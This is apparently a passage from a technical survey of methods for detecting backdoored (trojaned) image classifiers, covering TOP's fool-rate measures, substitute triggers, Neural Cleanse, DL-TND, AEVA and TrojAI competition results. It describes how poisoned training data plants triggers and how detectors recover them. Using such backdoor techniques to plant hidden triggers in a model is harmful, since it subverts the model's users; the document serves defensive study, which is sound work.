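Across 33 networks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images caused 93.7% of them to be classified as the target class without a trigger.

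Some networks in these tests had warp or sample-specific triggers, which suggests a way to fill the gap in the hyperplane argument. Even if no hyperplane separates the triggered images by their pixels, the network's layers may turn the trigger into a single direction. An attack that follows gradients through those layers could then push an image in that direction.

To test whether attacks do so, Karayalçin and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on clean images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives average similarities at the eighth layer for CIFAR-100 networks with 10% poisoned training data. The BPP trigger slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

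| Trigger | Images moved to the target class, of 3,200 | Similarity for those images | Similarity for all other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| WaNet (warp) | 128 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| BadNets (patch) | 243 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Attacks that reached the target class did so largely along the backdoor direction for BPP and the warp, but not for the patch. With the patch, some similarity appeared in the last layers, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the images being classified as the target class. This makes the alternative explanation of Fares and Nandakumar's overlap more plausible, since their networks also had patch triggers, although they used a different architecture and measure.

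The patch result is expected, because an attack limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 can imitate a slight warp but not a bright square. A sparse L1 attack can brighten a few pixels fully, so it might follow the backdoor direction where the L∞ attack did not. Karayalçin and colleagues ran only L∞ attacks, so this remains untested in their work.

Their results also show that attacks do not always favour the target class. On CIFAR-10, at the same poisoning rate, between 16% and 38% of images moved to the target class, depending on the trigger, compared with 11% if the nine other classes were equally likely. On CIFAR-100, an even split would send about 32 of 3,200 images to the target class, but only 7 moved there with a blended trigger.

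### Substitute triggers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, showed that a trojaned network responds to far more than its original trigger. They built working substitutes from the network and some test images, without seeing the trigger or the training data. Their method had four steps:

1. Put a denoiser in front of the network and average its answers over many noisy copies of each image. The combined classifier is harder to fool, and the perturbations that do fool it contain visible shapes and colours.
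2. Attack this classifier with a large L2 budget, usually 20 or 60.
3. Have a person look for suspicious regions in the resulting images, then crop one or make a new patch from its colours.
4. Paste the patch onto other images and test it on the original network.

Sun and colleagues tried this on six trojaned networks trained on ImageNet photographs. On every network, the best substitute succeeded more often than the original trigger, by 3.8 to 16.6 percentage points. In one five-class network, the trigger succeeded on 72.6% of images and the best substitute on 89.2%. Choosing the best of several substitutes makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but five of the eight substitutes they show for this network beat the trigger.

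The substitutes did not need to look like the trigger. Sun and colleagues planted a black-and-white trigger, whose colours also occur in pandas, in a network that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes. Two noisy crops that did not obviously resemble the trigger succeeded on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself.

Patches can also fool clean networks, but on clean ImageNet networks, patches made in the same way caused errors on at most about 8% of images. The contrast was weaker on networks from TrojAI. On ten trojaned networks, the better of two substitutes succeeded on 83.5% to 100% of images, but patches also caused errors on 21% to 42% of images on two clean networks.

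In a small user study, two people used the method to judge 50 TrojAI networks each and were right 94% and 90% of the time. Two others, who saw ordinary adversarial images instead, were right 66% and 82% of the time.

These experiments are evidence that the target region is broad and can be reached in many ways, which should make it easier for a search to find. They give little evidence about how near it is, because a patch of 30 by 30 pixels covers 2,700 colour values, and replacing them can change the image by far more than the L1 budgets of 5 or 12 in the previous section.

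### Smooth decisions around triggered images

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, report a result that at first seems to contradict the sensitivity hypothesis: a trojaned network's answers are unusually stable around images that contain the trigger. They added random Gaussian noise to each image at least 250 times, recorded the share p_k of noisy copies that the network assigned to each class k, and computed the entropy

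−Σ p_k ln p_k.

The entropy is 0 if every copy gets the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread over more classes.

Images with an active trigger had much lower entropy than clean images in the same network, while a pattern the network had not trained on had no such effect. Entropy was lower for triggers that worked more reliably, with a correlation of −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 across 79 combinations of trigger, network and target class on Fashion MNIST. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the rest of the image irrelevant to the network's prediction.

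Grosse and colleagues measured what happens once an image is inside the target region, while the sensitivity hypothesis is about how far clean images are from that region. Both the finding and the hypothesis can be true if the region is wide and close to clean images. Testing the hypothesis with their measure would require comparing results for clean images in trojaned and clean networks.

An image's classification can be stable under random noise but change under a small adversarial attack. In the nine-pixel example, the patch raises the score to 4.1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel typically moves the score by only about 0.3, because the nine random changes largely cancel out, so the triggered image stays in the target class. A clean image with a score of −4 is just as stable under noise, but an attack that brightens five chosen pixels moves it across the boundary.

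The finding counts against one version of the boundary argument, in which the network memorises each poisoned image separately. The target region would then consist of small pockets inside other classes, and a little noise would push a triggered image out of its pocket. Grosse and colleagues describe this as a common intuition and found the opposite. A broad target region is also consistent with the many substitute triggers that Sun and colleagues found.

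Attacks on triggered images support the same conclusion. Karayalçin and colleagues found that these attacks had to push strongly against the backdoor direction in the later layers to change the network's answer. They also cite earlier work on convolutional networks in which changing the answer took substantially more PGD steps for triggered images than for clean ones.

Grosse and colleagues found a more serious difficulty for detection when they tested patterns that nobody had planted. They ran Neural Cleanse on clean and trojaned networks to get one pattern per class. Every pattern worked on 100% of the images in a further test, and their smoothness test classified every one as a backdoor, including those from the clean networks. Ordinary universal perturbations gave no consistent result. A clean network can therefore also have a broad region that a single pattern reaches from every image,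 so a detector has to rely on how small that pattern is or how easily an attack finds it.

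## Whether a perturbation made for one image fools the model on others

TOP (short for "transferability of perturbation"), the detector that Huster and Ekwedike published in 2021, measures how well perturbations made for one image fool the network on others. It attacks each clean image separately, adds every resulting perturbation to every image, and counts how often the network's prediction changes. An attack on a clean network can exploit details of the one image it starts from, so the perturbation may have little effect on other images. If the network is trojaned, the attack may instead find the backdoor, which can change the prediction on nearly all of them.

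TOP tests whether an attack that uses only one image happens to produce a universal perturbation, meaning one that works on every image. It does not search for such a perturbation deliberately, which Grosse and colleagues found succeeds even in clean networks.

### Fool rate and fool concentration

Suppose the defender has N clean images, and δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds for image xᵢ. The fool rate is the share of all N² pairs in which δᵢ changes the network's prediction for xⱼ:

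FR = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ + δᵢ) ≠ f(xⱼ)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The fool concentration counts only the changes that lead to a single class c, and uses the class that gives the highest count:

FC = max over c of (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ + δᵢ) = c and f(xⱼ) ≠ c].

Here is an invented case with three images. Each cell gives the new prediction, if there is one.

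| | Coat image | Bag image | Boot image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for the coat | Sandal | Sandal | No change |
| Perturbation made for the bag | No change | Sandal | Sandal |
| Perturbation made for the boot | No change | No change | Shirt |

Five of the nine predictions change, so the fool rate is 5/9, or 0.56. Four of the five become "sandal", so the fool concentration is 4/9, or 0.44.

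Both sums include each image paired with its own perturbation. These pairs don't measure transfer, because each perturbation was made to fool that image. Without them, both values in the example fall to 2/6, or 0.33. The own-image pairs distort the values less as the number of images grows. If every perturbation fools only its own image, the fool rate is 1/N, which is 0.33 for three images and 0.01 for 100.

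Fool concentration (FC) is meant to distinguish a backdoor from general fragility. A backdoor with one target class should raise both FC and the fool rate (FR), whereas a fragile clean network can have a high FR but a low FC if its changed predictions scatter over many classes. Each changed prediction goes to exactly one class, so in a network with K classes, FC lies between FR/K and FR.

The number of classes also limits FC. Images already in the target class cannot move into it, so if the images are spread evenly across the K classes, FC cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, which is 0.8 for five classes and 0.96 for 25. The limit is much lower for a trigger that affects only one source class. With 25 classes, a perturbation with exactly the same effect as the trigger would change the prediction for only 4% of images.

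Fool concentration works best if attacks on a trojaned network favour the target class, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that untargeted attacks on trojaned networks were highly likely to end in the target class, whichever class the attacker had chosen for the trojan. Karayalçin and colleagues found that their attacks favoured the target class on CIFAR-10 but not always on CIFAR-100, and they conclude that the tendency is largely confined to datasets with few classes. Even in CIFAR-100 networks where around 5% of images moved to the target class, other classes received similar shares.

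Both results concern the class that an attacked image itself moves to (the diagonal of the table above), so they do not measure transfer to other images. The CIFAR-100 finding is still a reason for caution about using fool concentration on transformers with many classes, a case that TOP's original tests did not cover.

### Four triggers on Fashion MNIST

Huster and Ekwedike first tried the idea on Fashion MNIST, using two network architectures and four triggers. They ran the sparse L1 attack with the settings given earlier: a sparsity of 0.99, a budget of 5 and 50 restarts of ten steps. This takes 500 gradient calculations per image, or 50,000 for 100 images. Testing every perturbation on every image takes another 10,000 predictions.

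The clean networks had a fool rate of 0.08, while the trojaned ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.81. However, the comparison includes only two clean networks, one for each architecture. That is too few to estimate how much the fool rate varies among clean networks, and a detector's false alarm rate depends on that variation.

Two of the triggers, the checkerboard patch and the watermark, are the ones that a hyperplane can separate from clean images. Huster and Ekwedike designed the other two so that no linear model could separate them:

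- The 3-pixel flip reflects three pixels around their average values. If a pixel averages 0.4 across the dataset, a value of 0.7 becomes 0.1, and 0.1 becomes 0.7.
- The CDF flip reverses a pixel's rank. It uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of images in which the pixel is no brighter than a given value. A value near the top of the pixel's range across images becomes one equally near the bottom.

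Neither flip changes a pixel's average over the dataset, so the hyperplane argument does not apply. A network can only detect a flipped pixel by comparing it with the rest of the picture.

A perturbation should transfer less well with such triggers. Three pixels can be bright or dark in eight combinations, and a perturbation that imitates the flip on one image would imitate it only on images with the same combination. If all eight were equally common, the expected fool rate would be 0.125. Pixels in pictures of clothes tend to be bright or dark together, which makes some combinations much more common and raises the expected rate. Even so, all the trojaned networks had fool rates of at least 0.30.

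The watermark result is also unexpected, because the attack changes few pixels and a watermark changes many. Suppose a watermark brightens all 784 pixels by 0.1, and the network detects it by adding up all the pixel values. The watermark raises the sum by 78.4, while an attack with an L1 budget of 5 can raise it by at most 5, so a sparse attack would miss the trojan. The attack did reveal the trojans in the real networks, which suggests that those networks relied on some pixels far more than others, or that the target class's region extends well beyond images with the full watermark.

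Fashion MNIST is a favourable test for sparse attacks. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that its images usually have large black backgrounds. Brightening a few background pixels therefore has the same effect as pasting on a small grey patch, and a perturbation made for one image creates the same patch on most others. On photographs, adding the same amount to a pixel gives a different colour in each image.

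### From one score to a probability

To turn the fool concentration s into a probability that a network is trojaned, Huster and Ekwedike used Platt scaling, which is logistic regression with one input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

They fitted a and b to a few networks known to be clean or trojaned, and repeated the test 500 times with different random choices. The cross-entropy was 0.382 with one clean and one trojaned example, and 0.275 with ten of each. The AUC was 0.962 in every case because the formula changes the scores' scale but not their order. The example networks were therefore useful only for setting the detector's confidence.

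TrojAI's goal was a cross-entropy of half of ln 2, or about 0.347, which a detector would just reach if it always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71. With two example networks of each kind, TOP's cross-entropy on Fashion MNIST was already slightly better, at 0.341.

Huster and Ekwedike also fitted the formula to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another. The table gives the cross-entropy for each pair of triggers in each direction.

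| Triggers | Cross-entropy in the two directions |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard and watermark | 0.33 and 0.37 |
| Checkerboard and 3-pixel flip | 0.18 and 0.43 |
| Checkerboard and CDF flip | 0.24 and 0.34 |
| Watermark and 3-pixel flip | 0.26 and 0.36 |
| Watermark and CDF flip | 0.32 and 0.27 |
| 3-pixel flip and CDF flip | 0.03 and 0.07 |

All twelve values are well below the 0.693 of a detector that always outputs 0.5, and nine meet TrojAI's goal. The two flips, which the hyperplane argument does not cover, have the lowest values. The test is easier than it may sound, because only a and b come from the other trigger's networks and the score itself is the same. It checks whether a threshold that suits one trigger also suits another, in networks trained on the same pictures of clothes.

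### Attacking with a filter

An additive perturbation imitates an Instagram-style filter poorly because a filter's effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's original colour. For example, a filter that halves the red in a picture changes a red sign a lot and a grey road much less. The difference between the filtered picture and the original therefore contains the outline of the sign. Adding that difference to another picture would leave a faint image of the sign there instead of halving the second picture's red.

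Another difficulty is that a budget large enough to allow a filter would also let an attack fool a clean network. TrojAI's networks take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 values, so a filter that changes each value by 0.1 has an L1 norm of about 15,000. With the same budget, an attack could change a fifth of the image by 0.5 per value. NIST made some signs in round 2 small enough to fit in that area, so the attack could repaint the entire sign.

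TOP therefore uses a second kind of attack for these triggers, the adversarial filter. It changes the image by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the values at and around it. The weights, called the kernel, are the same everywhere in the image. The attack adjusts the kernel to make the network misclassify one image, and the budget limits the kernel instead of the total change to the pixels. TOP then applies the kernel to the other images and calculates the fool rate and fool concentration as before, with the filtered image in place of xⱼ + δᵢ.

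A kernel can imitate a sepia filter with only nine weights, which make each output colour a weighted sum of the pixel's red, green and blue. Because the weights do not depend on the image, they apply the same filter to any other picture. The imitation is not always exact, since filters can also change contrast curves or darken the corners, which a single convolution cannot do.

### Combining the scores

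A defender does not know the trigger's type or size. In round 2, NIST's triggers covered between 2% and 25% of the image area, or roughly 3,000 to 38,000 colour values. A budget that suits the smallest triggers is far too low to reproduce the largest, but raising it to suit the largest may be enough to fool every clean network. TOP therefore runs both kinds of attack with several budgets and gets a score from each.

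Logistic regression combines these scores into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)).

Huster and Ekwedike pruned the regression to keep only scores with positive weights. Under their hypothesis, a perturbation that transfers well is evidence of a trojan, so a higher score should never make a network look cleaner. Without this restriction, the regression could overfit. Scores at neighbouring budgets tend to rise and fall together, and a regression fitted to a few networks might give one score a weight of 5 and its neighbour −4. The result would then depend mostly on small differences between the two scores, which could be due to chance in the example networks.

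Each added budget requires another full set of attacks, and TrojAI allowed little time. Round 3 submissions had 36 hours to judge 288 networks, an average of seven and a half minutes each (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!*). In round 2, they had 24 hours for 144 networks, or ten minutes each.

### Results on TrojAI networks

Huster and Ekwedike compared fool rate and fool concentration on the networks from TrojAI's first three rounds, over a range of L1 budgets. Fool rate separated clean from trojaned networks well in every round, but they used fool concentration for the detector because it gave a stronger signal. They calibrated the detector on a random quarter of each round's training networks, or about 250 to 280 networks.

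| Round | Trigger | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polygon | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Polygon | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Filter | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Both types | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 3 | Polygon | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Filter | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 3 | Both types | 0.83 | 0.50 |

TOP ranked networks far better than chance but was not accurate enough to decide on its own whether a network was safe. An AUC of 0.85 means that a clean network is ranked as more suspicious than a trojaned one in about one comparison in seven. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.61 would have a cross-entropy of 0.50. TOP came close to TrojAI's cross-entropy goal of 0.347 only on the round 3 polygons.

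The adversarial training in round 3 did not weaken detection of polygons. This training prepares a network for slight changes across the whole image, which NIST computed with at most 16 PGD steps. A sparse attack can make a few pixels completely black or white, so the training may do little to hide a shortcut that depends on a bright patch. The result for filters fits this explanation, because filters also make moderate changes across the whole image, and the AUC for detecting them fell from 0.86 to 0.79. However, Huster and Ekwedike did not isolate the cause, and the two rounds used different networks.

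The round 2 figures suggest that knowing the trigger type helps. If a single set of scores had produced all three results against the same clean networks, the AUC for both types together would be a weighted average of the separate values, 0.86 and 0.89, but it is 0.85. Either the detector or the set of clean networks must have differed between the tests. A real defender cannot choose a detector to suit the trigger, so the results for both types together are the better guide.

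TOP also seems to detect many triggers that affect only some classes. Suppose triggers for one, two and all classes were equally common among round 2's polygon networks, and TOP ranked every network with a universal trigger above every clean one. An overall AUC of 0.89 would still require an AUC of at least 0.83 on the networks whose trigger affected one or two classes. Perturbations in those networks may therefore transfer to images from classes that the trigger does not affect, as they did with the flips on Fashion MNIST.

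NIST varied trigger size, the share of poisoned images and the network architecture in round 1, and concluded that none of them predicted how difficult a trojan was to detect in that round. Its plots of cross-entropy showed no strong relationship with any of the three. One might expect trigger size to matter, because a smaller trigger brings the target class's region closer to clean images.

### Matched and mismatched attacks

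The tests with only one kind of attack give the most direct evidence on whether the norm has to suit the trigger. Adversarial filters worked fairly well on polygon triggers, with AUCs above 0.7 in both rounds that contained both trigger types. Sparse L1 attacks did worse on filter triggers, but still better than chance. Matching the attack to the trigger therefore helps, but a mismatched attack can still detect some trojaned models.

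Huster and Ekwedike then applied the detector to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a filter trigger. They calibrated it on eight networks and tested it on two, repeating this with different random splits. The adversarial filters alone gave an AUC of 0.92 and a cross-entropy of 0.46. Adding the L1 attacks lowered the AUC to 0.84 and raised the cross-entropy to 0.54, because the regression had only eight networks from which to estimate how much weight to give each score.

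These figures are imprecise because the splits imply only ten networks in total. If five were clean and five trojaned, there would be just 25 pairs of one clean and one trojaned network, and the gap between 0.92 and 0.84 would amount to about two of those pairs.

### Calibrating on few or unfamiliar networks

TOP ranked TrojAI's clean and polygon-triggered networks well when calibrated on only one clean and one trojaned network, with an AUC above 0.8 in all three rounds. It needed more examples to produce good probabilities, with the cross-entropy reaching 0.5 at between 4 and 32 example networks, depending on the round. These figures are averages over 200 random choices of examples, so a defender who picked an unusual pair could do much worse.

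The example networks in that test came from the same round as the networks being tested. A defender who downloads a network from a public repository may have no comparable examples, so Huster and Ekwedike also calibrated the detector on one round and tested it on another. Between rounds 2 and 3, which had the same trigger types, the AUC was 0.75 in one direction and 0.79 in the other. Between rounds 1 and 2 it was 0.77 and 0.88, and between rounds 1 and 3 it was 0.70 and 0.68. The six AUCs average 0.76.

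In this experiment, calibrating and testing on the same round gave AUCs of 0.87, 0.78 and 0.76 for rounds 1, 2 and 3. The last two are lower than the 0.85 and 0.83 in the earlier table, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Calibrating on networks from another round lowered the AUC only slightly on average. The main exception was the combination of rounds 1 and 3, which differ in their trigger types, architectures, number of classes and use of adversarial training. All three rounds used invented traffic signs on photographs of roads, so the test gives little evidence about networks that classify other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

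### A threshold without example networks

Xiang and colleagues developed a closely related measure that needs no example networks. They studied classifiers with only two classes, where a detector cannot look for one class that stands out from many others. Their measure, expected transferability (ET), is the probability that a perturbation found for a random image X also changes the prediction for a different random image Y of the same class.

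For a given pair of images, a perturbation may transfer in both directions, in one or in neither. Write p_both for the probability of both and p_none for the probability of neither. Adding the chance of transfer from X to Y to the chance from Y to X counts the two-way pairs twice, so

2·ET = (1 − p_none) + p_both, and ET = ½ + ½(p_both − p_none).

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when two-way transfer is more common than no transfer. Xiang and colleagues use ½ as the threshold for every network. The formula holds for both clean and trojaned networks, so the threshold works only if their ET values fall on opposite sides of it.

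The argument for clean networks is that a perturbation barely large enough to fool the network on one image seldom fools it on another. Xiang and colleagues tested this on one clean network for each of six datasets, with 50 pairs of images per network. For most pairs, fooling the network on both images with a single perturbation took a larger L2 norm than fooling it on either image separately.

For trojaned networks, they prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger works on every image and its L2 norm is at most ε, the amount by which the search may overshoot the smallest possible perturbation. This condition is hard to meet. The nine-pixel patch from earlier has an L2 norm of 2.7, while a perturbation of 0.5 is usually enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A search that stops close to the smallest perturbation is therefore unlikely to find the patch, but allowing an overshoot of 2.7 weakens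 the argument about clean networks. TOP avoids the problem by using a fixed budget, so the attack can keep looking for a stronger perturbation after it has fooled the first image.

The threshold worked well in practice. Xiang and colleagues used 20 clean images per class to search for faint additive patterns on networks with that type of trigger, and for small patches on networks with patch triggers. They repeated each search from random starting points until the perturbations from four runs in a row transferred to no new images.

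| Search | Trojaned classifiers with all target classes found | Clean classifiers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Additive pattern | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patch | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

A defender who does not know the trigger type would have to run both searches, and would then wrongly flag about one in ten clean classifiers. Thresholds based on the size of the perturbation or patch did not carry over between datasets in the same way, partly because larger images tend to need larger patches.

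Xiang and colleagues also tested networks with more than two classes, grouping all the classes except the suspected target into one. Each network's highest ET for any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine trojaned networks, and between 0 and 0.27 in three clean ones. Three clean networks are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### From perturbations to weights

Huster and Ekwedike later worked on detectors that use a network's weights without running any images through it. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weight matrices was useless as a detection score for image classifiers from a September 2022 TrojAI round, because its distribution was so similar in clean and trojaned networks. They had considered weight size because a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger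 might have larger weights, an idea close to the sensitivity hypothesis. Average weight size can also fail to reveal poisoning in the previous section's linear model, where poisoning adds weight in the trigger's direction but shrinks the weights in all others.

Individual weights were more informative. Huster and colleagues trained a logistic regression on selected weights from many clean and trojaned networks of the same architecture, and got an AUC of 0.99 in the September 2022 round. They also reused TOP's checkerboard and watermark triggers on Fashion MNIST, training the detector on one trigger and testing it on the other. The AUCs were at first close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.63. Networks trained from different random starting weights can store the same feature in different places, so a given position in the weight list has no fixed meaning. Sorting each layer's weights by value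 raised the AUCs to between 0.83 and 1.0.

The weight-based detector generally needed about 50 example networks for each architecture, whereas TOP could rank networks from more than twenty architectures after calibration on a single pair. The weight-based detector also failed in TrojAI's round 13, an object-detection round whose test networks had different triggers from the training networks, with an AUC of 0.52. Only one team's method exceeded 0.8 in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger, although it takes much more computation than reading the weights.

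## How small a perturbation is enough to redirect every image

TOP makes a perturbation for one image and checks whether it works on others. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) instead searches directly for one small change that sends images of every class to the same class. Clean networks have such changes too, so Neural Cleanse tests for a trojan by how small the change can be. In a trojaned network, the attacker's target class should need a much smaller change than the other classes, because no trigger was planted for them.

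### The search for the smallest mask

For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and the pattern p that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over the defender's clean images. The formula inside f is the one for a patch, except that mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3, for example, mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the original pixel. These intermediate values allow the search to follow gradients, which a mask of only zeros and ones would not.

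The first term falls as more images move to class t, and the second grows with the size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ, which balances the two terms, during the search to keep the share of redirected images above 99%.

The penalty applies to the mask, not to the change in pixel values. The nine-pixel patch from the earlier examples has a mask norm of 9, although its L1 norm as a perturbation is 8.1. With a mask, the search replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so a recovered patch looks the same on every photograph.

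### The outlier test

Mask norms vary with the size of the images and with how different the classes look, so no single threshold suits every network. Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one network with each other, and so needs no example networks. It measures how far each norm lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of those distances:

score = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

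The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class with a small mask and a score above 2 counts as a target class.

Suppose a network with ten classes has mask norms of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and their median is 4.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 6.67. The smallest mask scores 80/6.67, or about 12, which is far above the cut-off, and the next smallest scores 1.5.

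Medians make the outlier easier to detect because it distorts them less than it distorts the mean and standard deviation. In this example, the mask of 20 pulls the mean down to 92.5 and raises the standard deviation to 24.7, so that mask lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

The cut-off of 2 is lenient because the test applies it to every class. If a clean network's norms followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. At least one class would do so, causing a false alarm, in about a fifth of clean networks with ten classes and more than half of those with 43. Real norms may be less spread out at the low end, which would make false alarms less common.

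### What Neural Cleanse recovered

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They had trojaned four of the networks themselves, using a small white square as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers trojaned by another team, one with a square and one with a watermark made of text and a symbol. The highest score was above 3 in every trojaned network and below 2 in every clean one. The test found the right target class every time, but it also flagged 23 other classes in a network with 1,283 classes and one in a network with 2,622.

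The recovered masks were smaller than the real triggers, and in the last three networks much smaller:

| Network | Mask norm of the real trigger | Mask norm of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Other team's faces, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Other team's faces, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

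In the first four networks, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the trigger and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different but still activated the neurons that responded most to the real trigger. Like the substitute triggers that Sun and colleagues made, these patches show that a detector can find a backdoor without reconstructing the attacker's trigger.

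The search has to run once for every class. For the network with 1,283 classes, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for every class, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random.

### Comparing universal and single-image perturbations

DL-TND, a detector from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, uses the same kind of mask and penalty but does not judge a network by the mask's size. It needs at least one clean image per class. For each class k, it computes two kinds of perturbation:

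- A universal perturbation that changes the prediction for every image outside class k but leaves images of class k alone.
- A separate perturbation for each image outside class k that moves this one image to k.

If k is the target class, the trigger meets both descriptions, so both searches may find it. To test this, DL-TND applies the universal perturbation and the single-image perturbation to the same image and computes the cosine similarity of the resulting activations in the network's second-to-last stage. It uses the median similarity over the images as the score for class k.

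The universal search does not specify a target class for the images outside class k. In a clean network, the universal perturbation might move them to several classes, while the single-image perturbations all lead to k. Activations so close to the output depend heavily on the predicted class, so the score may partly measure whether the universal perturbation also leads to k. If it does, that is still evidence of a trojan, but not that the two perturbations use the same shortcut.

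Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 85 trojaned and 85 clean networks, with two or five clean images per class. The AUC rounded to 1 on all three datasets. With a fixed similarity threshold of 0.7, DL-TND caught 82 of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged one clean one. The results were worse when it used the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse:

| Dataset and trigger | Trojaned networks caught by DL-TND | Caught by Neural Cleanse | Clean networks wrongly flagged by DL-TND | Wrongly flagged by Neural Cleanse |
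|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 33 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| German traffic signs, patch | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Nine ImageNet classes, watermark | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The similarity scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but a defender without example networks would not know where to set the threshold. The outlier test avoids that problem, though it flagged 18 of 85 clean networks.

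Neural Cleanse did worst on watermarks, as expected, since it searches for small masks. However, only the ImageNet networks had watermarks, and their input images were also larger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose only from 0.96 with one image per class to 0.98 with two. The strength of the backdoor affected the AUC more. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, the trigger worked on 99% of images and the AUC was 0.99. With 0.5% poisoning, the trigger worked on 30% of images and the AUC fell to 0.82.

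A related detector, DF-TND, needs no clean images. It starts from random noise, searches for a sparse change that strongly activates the network's neurons, and checks whether the output for one class rises sharply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.99 on ten trojaned and ten clean networks for each of two datasets. In a test with clean-label attacks on 40 networks, they reported an AUC of 0.92. They did not report a clean-label test of DL-TND.

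### Looking for peaks with labels alone

All of these searches compute gradients from the network's weights. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, estimated gradients from the predicted classes alone. For each class t, their detector works as follows:

1. Blend a clean image from another class with an image of class t until the prediction is about to switch to t.
2. Add many small random perturbations to the blend. Average them, with a plus sign for those that produce class t and a minus sign for the rest. The average approximates the gradient.
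3. Use such estimates to find a perturbation that moves the image to class t, with a penalty on its L1 norm.
4. Divide the absolute changes by their total, and record the largest. This is the adversarial peak.
5. Take the highest peak among the images of each source class, and add these up to get the score for class t.

The final step is an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse, but it flags unusually high scores and has a cut-off of 4. Guo and colleagues chose this value using a separate set of networks.

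A small trigger should produce a high peak because the changes concentrate on its pixels. A perturbation spread evenly over a 4-by-4 trigger puts 1/16 of its total on each pixel, compared with 1/1,024 if it were spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger's area falls to zero as the number of poisoned images grows without limit. Attackers usually poison only a small share of the data, so much of the perturbation could still fall outside the trigger.

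In a CIFAR-10 network with a 4-by-4 patch, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than the highest peak for the other classes, so one image is not enough to identify the target class. If images were independent, the chance that six images all gave peaks this low would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA uses 40 images per class.

The next table gives AEVA's accuracy. A trojaned network counts as correct only if the detector flags its target class and no other.

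| Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 patch | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 4-by-4 patch, faintly blended | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label attack | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| "Invisible" trigger | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

Guo and colleagues call the faint patch a watermark, but it covers only 16 pixels. They exclude faint watermarks that cover the whole image, arguing that these make a network too unstable for an attacker to use. In their CIFAR-10 test, slight random noise changed the predictions of such networks on 67.8% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for clean networks.

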